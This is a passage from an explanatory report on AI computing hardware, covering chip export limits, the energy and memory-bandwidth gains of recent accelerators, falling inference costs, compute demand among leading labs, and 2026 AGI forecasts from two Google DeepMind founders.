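One estimate partly isolates the effect of hardware. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to NVIDIA chips abroad. Moonshot has an interest in how officials view such a restriction, and it has not yet had to work without those chips. The estimate also reflects more than feature size, because Chinese factories make too few accelerators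 as well as less advanced ones, and export rules restrict the fast memory that accelerators need.

### Where smaller features still matter

#### Energy per operation

Smaller transistors reduce the energy that each operation takes. For the three steps from "16 nm" to "5 nm", TSMC advertised power savings of about 35%, 40% and 30% at the same speed. Together they leave

0.65 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.27

of the original power, a 3.7-fold improvement. On 16-bit numbers the P100 uses about 14 picojoules per operation and the B200 about 0.44, a 32-fold improvement. Shrinking therefore accounts for 3.7 of it, and better design for a factor of almost nine.

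For a site with a fixed electricity supply, energy per operation matters more than chip prices. If shrinking stops reducing it, the site can do more work only with a better design, numbers with fewer bits or a larger power supply. The 2020 roadmap expected shrinking to cut energy per operation by only about 11% per generation, which would let the same supply power about 12% more operations. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's overview draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, so adding power instead is a major construction project.

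#### Memory

From the P100 to the B200, 16-bit arithmetic became 106 times as fast, but reading from memory became only 11 times as fast. The B200 has to perform about 280 operations for each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, compared with 29 for the P100.

Running a language model for one user falls far short of this. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training has set, stored at one byte each. To produce each token, a simple model of this kind reads all 100 gigabytes and does about two operations per parameter. One B200 gives these limits:

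- memory: 8,000 ÷ 100 = 80 tokens per second
- arithmetic: 4.5 × 10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 22,500 tokens per second

If a processor served one user at a time, its arithmetic circuits would sit idle more than 99% of the time. Operators therefore process requests from hundreds of users together, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. Each user's conversation also takes up memory, which limits how many can be served at once. More memory on the processor itself would help, but it is expensive because SRAM scaling has stalled.

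Programmers can work around part of the problem. Many models, for example, use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI measured how the time several models take to start answering grows with the length of the input. The time grew with the square of the length in GPT-5.6 and almost in proportion to it in two Claude 5 models. At those rates, an input ten times as long would make the wait about 100 times as long in GPT-5.6 and about ten times as long in the Claude models.

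#### The cost of running models

Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Computing per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so nearly all of the fall comes from smaller models, better software and competition between sellers. By Epoch AI's index, capacity for running AI agents also grew faster than the raw computing power of the chips, 4.6-fold in a year compared with 2.6-fold.

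Even so, users want more AI output than suppliers can provide. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company can spend less per question than it did last year and still run short of chips, because agents work for hours and produce far more text than chatbots do.

The supply of computing power will also matter more to the leading developers as they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their spending keeps growing three- to fourfold a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much each year, their computing power will grow four- to fivefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold for the world. At those rates they would need all the world's AI computing power within two or three years of 2025, so their growth has to slow before then to the rate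 at which factories can add computing power. A factory that processes a fixed number of wafers can add more only by getting more computing power from each wafer, and denser transistors are one of the few ways to do this.

### AGI forecasts in 2026

Two founders of Google DeepMind now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that he was "updating nearer and nearer" and expected it in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. That would be between late 2028 and late 2029. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

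Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", meaning a system that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. On November 25 he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 above 50%, provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Both men help run a company that is trying to build AGI, so they know its unreleased work but also have reasons to be optimistic.

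These dates are close to Moravec's forecast of the 2020s, but his forecast was for a $1,000 machine, and today's developers use much more expensive hardware. At his figure of 10^14 operations per second, a $1,000 machine would take about 32,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Developers finish such a run in a few months by using more than ten thousand accelerators at once.
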